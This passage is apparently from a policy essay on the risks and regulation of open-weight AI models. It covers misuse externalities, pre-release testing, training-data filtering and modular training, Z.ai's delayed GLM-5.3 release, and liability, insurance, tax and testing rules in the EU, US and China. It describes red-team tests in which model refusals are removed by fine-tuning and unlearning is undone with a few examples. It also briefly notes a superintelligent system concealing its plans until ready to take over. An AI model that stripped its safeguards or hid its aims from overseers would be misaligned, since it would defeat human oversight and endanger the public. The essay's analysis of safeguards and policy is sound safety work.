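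Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is slightly less confident that the same is true of models that could greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. His essay predates the open models of 2026, so it does not endorse releasing them.

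### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also opposes a campaign against open weights, but mainly for political reasons. In his August 2026 essay, he says that open weights are the only way an AI model can truly belong to its user. He argues that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights will last, because he expects criminals to misuse them and governments to respond with bans.

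Alexander thinks the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands action after a small one. He expects costly hacks, or an AI-assisted anthrax attack that kills a few people, to bring restrictions before anything much worse happens. He thinks campaigners who tried to ban open weights now would probably fail, and would lose the goodwill of the strong and sincere coalition opposing them. He would save that effort for the risk of AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would conceal its plans until it was ready to succeed.

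The strongest counterargument, as Alexander acknowledges, is that there might be no attack early enough to serve as a warning. Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent too. If it tripled their frequency, the chance would fall to e^(−1.5), or 22%.

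He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough. That is plausible only if investigators can tell that an open model was involved. A government might also respond to hacking with better computer security and do nothing about biology.

### How the costs of closure differ from misuse

When a developer keeps its weights closed, the public loses research that outsiders cannot do and useful work that people abandon because the price is too high. These losses are externalities, like the harm from misuse, because they fall on people other than the developer.

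Customers usually know when a developer has raised its prices or cut them off, and many can complain, switch or ask a regulator for help. Victims of misuse often have no relationship with the developer and cannot know in advance that they are at risk. The ordinary harms of closure are also easier to correct, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights it has already released. Delay still does harm, since a patient who needed a discovery this year gains nothing if researchers make it in three years.

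Lasting political control would be much harder to correct, because a company or government that used closed AI to entrench itself could also weaken the courts and regulators that might have stopped it. Like the worst misuse, this danger is hard to estimate and could be permanent. Publishing weights early might help other people resist, but a government with far more computers could run many more copies of the same model.

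## What can a developer do before release to reduce the risk to others?

A developer has to take nearly all of its measures to protect outsiders before it publishes the weights, because afterwards it cannot see how people use their copies or change those copies. Measures are much more useful if they still work after a capable attacker has altered the model, and most filters and trained refusals do not.

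### Testing the version an attacker would build

Before release, a developer can run worst-case tests, which measure what the model could do after an attacker had altered it. The developer removes the refusals, trains the model further on a dangerous subject, and gives it tools such as web search. Testing only the version planned for release can badly underestimate the danger. OpenAI ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss in 2025. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before any open release of a frontier model, and they would also have testers edit the weights directly, compress the model and merge it with other models.

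Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to well-funded teams with skills and computers comparable to the developer's own. A developer has to plan for the strongest group even if it worries mostly about the weakest, because one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone. Tse and colleagues therefore want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, but they do not say how much lower.

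Test results also go out of date quickly. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and all of its improvements came from further training. Yet Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Tests of the June model would not have shown this increase.

Testing is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, though teaching a model new dangerous skills costs more, and so does hiring specialists to judge the results. Tests protect people only if the developer acts on them, and after a bad result the developer may have to give up the release, a larger loss than the money spent on testing. A good result is provisional, because attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as copies of the model exist.

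### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

If tests show that an altered model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might try "unlearning", further training meant to erase the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is similarly fragile, and an attacker can prompt the model to write the harmful examples needed to undo that training.

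Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves much less for anyone to recover from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. To find that text, they searched for suspicious technical terms and then used a small AI model to classify the documents that contained them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

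The filtered models did little better than random guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

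But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. Filtering therefore probably protects more against a novice, who would not know which papers to look for, than against a trained biologist. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer cannot be sure it has removed the right ones.

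A later paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), tested whether filtering still works as models grow, using models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. That is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many weights as the largest model they trained. Their attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, one six-hundredth of the maximum in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

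The main drawback of filtering training data is that it makes the model less useful. A finding that filtering does not harm unrelated tasks does not cover related ones, such as the virology work a vaccine laboratory would want the model to do. The developer also has to decide to filter before training begins, because applying it to a finished model means training the model again.

Filtering is less promising against hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software already has much of the skill an attacker needs. GLM-5.3's model card describes its hacking ability as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". But Z.ai had also let the model practise finding security flaws, so at least part of the gain was deliberate. A developer could leave out that practice, but doing so would have left Z.ai with less to offer the security companies that pay for its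 models.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer might want a full model for vetted biologists and a filtered one for everyone else. Filtering the training data would require training each model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for frontier models. Roland and colleagues propose a way to get both from one training run. Eight of the eleven researchers work at AE Studio, a software company that does AI safety research, and two work at Anthropic.

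A language model is a stack of layers, each with a large block of weights. Roland and colleagues add a much smaller block, called a module, to each layer for every sensitive subject. In their main experiment, training on a virology paper always switched on and updated the virology modules, but updated the rest of the model only half the time. Training on ordinary text always updated the main part of the model and switched on one randomly chosen module a fifth of the time, so that the model would work with or without it. Much of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in the virology modules, which a developer can delete before publishing the rest.

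In this experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Deleting a subject's modules removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it held up better than unlearning when the researchers fine-tuned the model to restore the knowledge. It worked far better than filtering when only some of the sensitive documents were labeled, which matters because no developer can find every dangerous document among trillions of words.

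A model keeps some ability in a subject after the module for it is removed. In a smaller trial with children's stories, Roland and colleagues deleted the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted the text of such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 65%. Stories about deadlines use the same everyday language as other stories, so some overlap is unavoidable, and the same is probably true of virology and the rest of biology.

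Modular training could also suit developers commercially. Anthropic already sells versions of Claude with different safeguards to different customers. A developer with removable modules could publish the safer part of a model and charge vetted customers for the whole, which would protect others without giving up all the income from the dangerous part. But nobody has shown that the method works on frontier models. Roland and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how much they would help someone in a laboratory. Somebody could also steal the full model.

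### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons before publishing them, which developers of leading open models have rarely done. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would keep the weights private for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. On launch day, only subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model, with API access and the weights to follow, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

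eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) that Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit-building features to vetted security partners. Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Axios reported that open-source maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their code with a GLM model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai.

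Z.ai published the weights roughly on schedule. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the publication to 28 August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August. The model card lists the hacking scores and explains at length how Z.ai measured them, but it omits the results of the safety review and any resulting changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it whether the delay made the model safer. Anthropic reported a month after the release that it had got past the model's safeguards.

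The weights came with an unusual licence. Noze explains that it lets people use, alter and sell the model almost without limit, with one condition. A company that sells access to the model must first pass a security review if its group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides the scope of that review. Companies that only build the model into their own products are exempt.

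This condition could improve safety a little if it led Amazon or Microsoft to monitor customers of GLM-5.3 more carefully, but it does nothing about an attacker who downloads the weights. It also gives Z.ai some power over its largest competitors in hosting. Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under a standard licence without the condition. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model. Flash is also the version that cheaply built an exploit in Anthropic's tests.

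### What two weeks can achieve

Under Commey's formula and illustrative rates, a two-week delay gives a selected defender about a 9% chance of being ready before both sophisticated attackers and the public have the model. If Z.ai published on 25 August, after eleven days, the chance was about 7%. A one-year delay would raise it to about 70%.

Defenders could also benefit more from a short delay by working faster. To have protection in place within two weeks half the time, they would have to deploy it in about 20 days on average, instead of the almost five months that Commey's rate implies. A company that controls its own software might manage that for a single urgent flaw, but a hospital that depends on dozens of suppliers probably could not.

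These figures may be too favourable to Z.ai. Commey's formula assumes that the selected defenders' fixes work, that no defender leaks the model, and that nobody else has access to it. However, Z.ai's subscribers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, though without its most sensitive features and on servers that Z.ai controlled. On the other hand, the flaws that Z.ai's models had already found could be repaired without any outside defender deploying GLM-5.3.

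A developer acting alone would find it hard to delay a release by a year, because comparable open models tend to arrive within about four months and it would lose its entire lead. A two-week delay would use up about an eighth of that lead.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. A company can enforce registration for as long as it hosts the model. Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights, and it acknowledged at launch that it would not be able to control what people did with them.

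### Who decides when a model is safe enough

Z.ai itself decided how long the delay would last and when the review was complete. Two proposals would make such decisions more systematic. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would tie how open a model can be to how well its developer can show that it is safe. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones.

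| | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers restrictions | The model passes a risk threshold for its abilities | The model's abilities, its possible users and the settings they use it in create more risk than society can absorb |
| Who sets the threshold | Government AI safety institutes, with specialists in fields such as biosecurity | A general framework, which each developer applies to its own model |
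| What happens to a risky but useful model | Verified researchers may download it, or people may use it without getting the weights | The developer releases it in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating whether to publish |
| What happens to the most dangerous models | Most of the world may never have access to them | The developer suspends or postpones release |
| Who checks | Mainly the safety institutes | Mainly the developer, with outside audits for models that exceed the closed frontier |

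*Beyond the Binary* is stronger on independence, because a safety institute earns nothing from a release. But the institutes would need legal powers to stop a developer that disagreed with them, and the paper acknowledges that their priorities differ. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's seems to focus more on particular applications. The proposed access for verified researchers is modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank. It would reduce the number of people who hold the weights, but one careless or dishonest researcher could still make them permanently public.

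The framework by Tse and colleagues is easier to adopt, because a developer can use it without waiting for a government. But it relies on a broad judgement rather than a test with a fixed pass mark, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. If they do, the most permissive developer still determines what the public can download, as in the unilateralist's curse.

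The framework, which Z.ai helped to write, also presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of a careful staged release. The source for this is a statement Z.ai posted on launch day, before the review had finished, so it could describe Z.ai's plans but not their results. If GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish on 14 August, a convincing account of the release would have to explain what made publication acceptable two weeks later. An outside auditor with access to the weights and the review could have checked that explanation without publishing any dangerous details.

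### Who pays for the protection

The developer pays for testing, filtering and delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. In the earlier invented example, a release carried $500 million of expected harm, of which the developer bore 2%. Suppose precautions would cost the developer $5 million and reduce the expected harm by a fifth, or $100 million. Society would be $95 million better off, but the developer would avoid only $2 million of harm to itself, so it would lose $3 million by taking them. It would come out ahead only if it bore more than 5% of the harm.

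Z.ai had little money to spare for reducing the risk to others. Its shares fell nearly 4% on the day it launched GLM-5.3, and eWeek quoted Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea calling its commercial position "completely unsustainable". A company in that position can manage a two-week delay, which also helps publicize its model as unusually powerful, but it has much less reason to retrain an expensive model because of a bad test result.

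Some precautions fit a developer's interests better than others. Filtering out a small amount of biological text costs little if few customers need it, and a developer that sells to security companies has a reason to help them early. *Beyond the Binary* warns that stronger protections may go unused without better incentives. The most expensive precautions are a long delay and a decision not to publish, since either means giving up income that a less careful rival can collect.

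## Could the law make developers bear the cost?

A government can try to make developers pay for harm through lawsuits, compulsory insurance or a tax, or it can forbid them to publish a model until someone has tested it. Both approaches work only on developers that a court or regulator can reach, so a rule that works on Amazon or Meta may have little effect on the next release from Moonshot or Z.ai.

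### Suing the developer

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. American judges often apply a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. A developer that refused to spend $5 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm would fail that test. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if an attacker used its model to do enormous damage. Negligence law would therefore make releases safer, but it wouldn't make developers consider whether to release at all unless a court treated publication itself as careless.

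Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. A developer under this rule would have to take into account every loss that victims could prove. How courts would treat an open release under either negligence or strict liability is uncertain. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found no precedent on whether it is negligent to release a frontier open model that later enables a large attack.

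The injury usually results from a criminal's use of the released model, and courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. They make exceptions when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a building where the landlord knew of earlier assaults. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a closer parallel to AI, another appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. No AI developer would concede that, and a general model has far more lawful uses than a murder manual. Legislators can also bar such lawsuits, as the US Congress did in 2005 when it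 blocked most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns.

The victim must also identify the model the attacker used, which investigators often cannot do, and show that the attack would not have happened without it. The developer can use the marginal-risk argument as a legal defence, claiming that the attacker would have used another model.

European law will soon make it somewhat easier for victims to get compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without requiring proof of carelessness. A manufacturer remains liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, and it is doubtful that a model is defective when it does exactly what an attacker asks. Only individuals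 can claim, so a hospital could not recover the cost of an attack on its computers. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, an exemption that a university could probably rely on more easily than Meta could.

### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

Even a perfect system of lawsuits would fail to deter some developers. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. It therefore takes too little care and engages in too many dangerous activities. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, which would mostly protect its victims.

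Suppose that a firm worth $40 billion faces a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. But the firm can pay at most $40 billion, so its expected liability is at most $40 million, or 8% of the expected harm, even if every victim wins in court. In practice it would bear less, because its shares would probably collapse long before anyone collected.

The effect of liability depends on the developer's size. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained $200 million from a release with this much expected harm. The table assumes that courts always make the developer pay everything it can.

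| Developer's assets | Expected liability | Expected result of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | Gain of $199 million |
| $40 billion | $40 million | Gain of $160 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | No gain or loss |
| $500 billion or more | $500 million | Loss of $300 million |

Liability would stop only the largest companies from making this release, and the most dangerous releases could then come from the developers with the least to lose. A large company might also publish through a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent responsible.

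Liability also distorts the choice of precautions. If the $40 billion firm spends $5 million to cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.08%, its expected liability falls by $8 million, so the precaution pays for itself. If the same $5 million instead cut the damage from $500 billion to $400 billion, society would benefit just as much, but the firm would save nothing because it would be bankrupt either way. The firm therefore has too little reason to pay for measures that only limit the damage from a disaster, such as helping hospitals prepare for one.

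### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Some AI disasters could be too large for developers to compensate the victims. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge developers for this risk by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose the $40 billion firm's model also has a 2% chance of enabling a smaller attack that costs $1 billion. The large disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and would leave $460 billion of damage unpaid, for an expected unpaid loss of $460 million. To make the firm count this amount in advance, a court hearing the smaller case would divide $460 million by 2% and add the result, $23 billion, to the damages. The firm would then face a 2% chance of paying $24 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing all $40 billion.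 Its expected cost would be $520 million, which equals the expected harm from both events.

The method works in theory, but the court would have to know both probabilities. If the chance of the large disaster were 0.01%, the right addition would be $2.3 billion, and no evidence at a trial could reliably show which probability was correct. American law would also need to change. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but in this example they are 23 times the compensation. Above all, the method fails if the large disaster comes first, or if nobody can trace the smaller attack to the model. Tracing is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own machine.

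Weil would also require developers to carry insurance for damages that exceed their own assets. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster would have good reason, before publication, to test the model, charge more for a dangerous one and refuse to cover a reckless release. In the example, an accurate premium for the large disaster would be at least $500 million, so a developer that expected to gain $200 million would not publish.

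Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of past accidents, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. If the law required developers to carry insurance, insurers might refuse to sell any, which would amount to a ban imposed by private companies, or they might exclude the worst cases. American nuclear reactor operators already have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, so victims or taxpayers would bear any larger losses unless Congress raised more from the operators.

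Small and non-profit developers have the strongest objection. EleutherAI collects no revenue from its Pythia models, so even a small premium could outweigh anything it gains by publishing them. A premium based on dangerous abilities should be close to zero for such models, but the insurer would first have to assess them. If an assessment cost $500,000, a university group might abandon the release, though Amazon would hardly notice the expense. The law could avoid most of this problem by exempting models with weak abilities. It would not be safe to exempt all small developers, because a small group can fine-tune a very capable open model for a dangerous task.

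### Why a release tax is hard to set

A tax paid before release does not depend on tracing an attack or on the developer still being in business afterwards. But the government would have to estimate each model's expected harm. If officials thought the chance of the $500 billion disaster was 0.1%, they would charge $500 million, which would stop the hypothetical release. At 0.01%, they would charge $50 million and the developer would publish.

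Taxing something easier to measure would not help much. A tax on model size would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, although GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. A tax on downloads would miss private copies. Any release tax would also miss foreign developers unless they had sales or property in the country that imposed it.

A government could instead pay developers for releases that benefit the public. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would reward developers for some of the benefits they currently earn nothing from, and they would have to meet the safety standards to get the money. But a developer that failed to meet them could still release its model, and would bear no more of the harm than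 it does now.

### Testing before release

In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to open models. If a regulator can block a model that fails mandatory testing, this safeguard works even when the developer could not pay for the harm, though it does not raise the share of harm that the developer bears. Testing also produces information that a developer may have no commercial reason to pay for.

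In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed testing all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than governments deciding in advance. The statement did not specify a pass mark or who would have the power to stop a release.

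Mishcon de Reya considers a threshold based on capability the right structure, but argues that AI laboratories should not set it alone. The firm also points out that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. *Responsibility follows control*, written by an open-weights supporter on dri.es, describes a wider dispute over whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns against government favouring one kind of model over another.

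These concerns are reasonable even if the test costs little. Officials will probably be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if they wrongly block a useful one. An agency could also use its power for political ends. A deadline for each decision, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers, though a developer should not be able to publish the model while its appeal is pending.

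### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives open developers a limited exemption. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under Article 53, developers need not prepare the technical documentation if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, but they must still meet the other two requirements. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026) that the EU should have asked for more openness about training data in return for the exemption.

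The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each training token. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The presumption would not apply even if the model were very good at hacking, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities.

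A licence that restricts use based on scale does not count as open source under Commission guidelines of July 2025. Z.ai might therefore lose the open-source exemption, because GLM-5.3's licence sets a special condition for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

Under the EU's AI Act, foreign developers that offer models in the EU have the same duties as European ones. But the largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and it is a penalty for breaking the rules, not a payment for the harm caused. A young company worth $40 billion might have revenue of only $1 billion, which would limit its fine to $30 million. The Commission can order a model off the European market but cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal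 with open models' cyber risks.

### The United States

American states have passed rules that apply to both open and closed developers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) found that many AI rules do not yet distinguish the two. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. All covered developers must report critical incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a release worth $200 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat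 violations. Neither law requires a model to pass a test before release.

Federal testing is voluntary and leaves out open models. An executive order in June set up a programme that gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from 新华网, the website of China's state news agency. On 4 August, officials told developers at a private meeting which models it would cover. The exemption seems to apply to open-weight models in general. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples, and The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models would be exempt. 新华网 cited American reports that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved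 sharply.

The programme therefore tests models that their developers can still switch off and exempts those that nobody can recall. It does cover the most capable American systems. The White House has not published the programme's rules, so outsiders cannot check the details. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported. Five Democratic senators asked for a law requiring permanent testing, but only of the most advanced American models.

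The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress in early September. It would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. As both articles describe it, the bill would warn users about Chinese models but would not make any developer pay for misuse.

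The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust "safe harbour" for leading laboratories that publish capable open models on a fixed schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the laboratories want protection from it so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The safe harbour would not cover lawsuits over misuse. The plan would give closed laboratories a reason to share benefits they now keep, and an outside evaluator could stop a dangerous release. But a laboratory could decline the deal, and foreign developers would not be part of it. The fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

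Federal law may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state AI laws that are less strict. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for liability rules and for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

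### China

China has no law that sets special conditions for publishing frontier weights, but its government could stop a Chinese company from doing so. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech, but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

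Some Chinese scholars want formal limits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May. Developers would register basic models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models that bear on national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the ban on weights that could help find flaws would cover many good programming models. The Commerce Ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

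For now, the official guidance is softer. TC260, an influential Chinese standards body, responded to the spread of open models in its 2025 safety framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. An official researcher told Chinese state media that the new version combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The framework is guidance and does not create a right to compensation.

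DeepSeek adopted its own tiers on 3 December, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company will test models intended for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service. A model weaker than the best existing open model in a given field needs only ordinary checks. One that matches or exceeds the best open model needs further analysis and approval from an internal committee. One that reaches the closed frontier also needs a clear safety margin. The policy rightly gives the first open model with an ability more scrutiny than the second. But the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the comparison becomes more lenient each time somebody publishes a stronger model.

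### When the model comes from another country

A strict American testing law could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous successor to Ergo. If Moonshot later published an equally dangerous model in Beijing, the law would mainly have delayed the release of such a model.

American courts would have trouble reaching a Chinese developer. A victim might win a case against Z.ai but collect only from its property in the United States. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, but guidance from China's supreme court lets judges refuse damages well above the actual loss, which would defeat Weil's method. A developer can also avoid a foreign market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, although this would not stop a criminal from using a copy.

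The American government also lacks an export rule for weights. Cheung and Wang explain that the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain. Limits on chips could slow the training of the next model but would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. The government could order American websites and cloud companies to stop hosting a foreign model, which would hinder amateurs more than a state agency with its own computers.

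Like a developer, a government can undercount harm that falls on others. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little because few people have enough computing power to threaten *China's* security with them. If only a fifth of a release's $500 million in expected harm fell inside China, a government that considered only its own citizens would count $100 million. The United States has the same incentive when an American company publishes a model. Even an otherwise perfect national rule could therefore allow too many releases if officials ignored foreign victims.

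An agreement between the two countries would first have to define which models it covered. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, so they would need common tests of dangerous abilities. Each developer would have to run these tests on a version of its model that does not refuse requests. Biology may be the easiest place to start. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. The two governments would also have to agree whether the developer of a model that fails must remove the dangerous ability, limit access to vetted users or never publish the weights.

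Neither government would readily give the other an unreleased model. Each could test its own companies' models and share the results, which the other could check once the weights were public. This makes an agreement on open releases easier to verify than one on secret training, which might require inspectors in data centres. But a government would discover a false result only after copies of the model had spread, so the agreement would need penalties severe enough to discourage cheating.

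Hedlin argues that a deal between the United States and China would be easier if both published frontier open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If the United States proposed limits while its best models stayed closed, China might suspect an attempt to cripple its industry. The two countries would also have to bring in France, the United Arab Emirates and any other country with a capable developer, and prevent theft of the models they decided not to publish.
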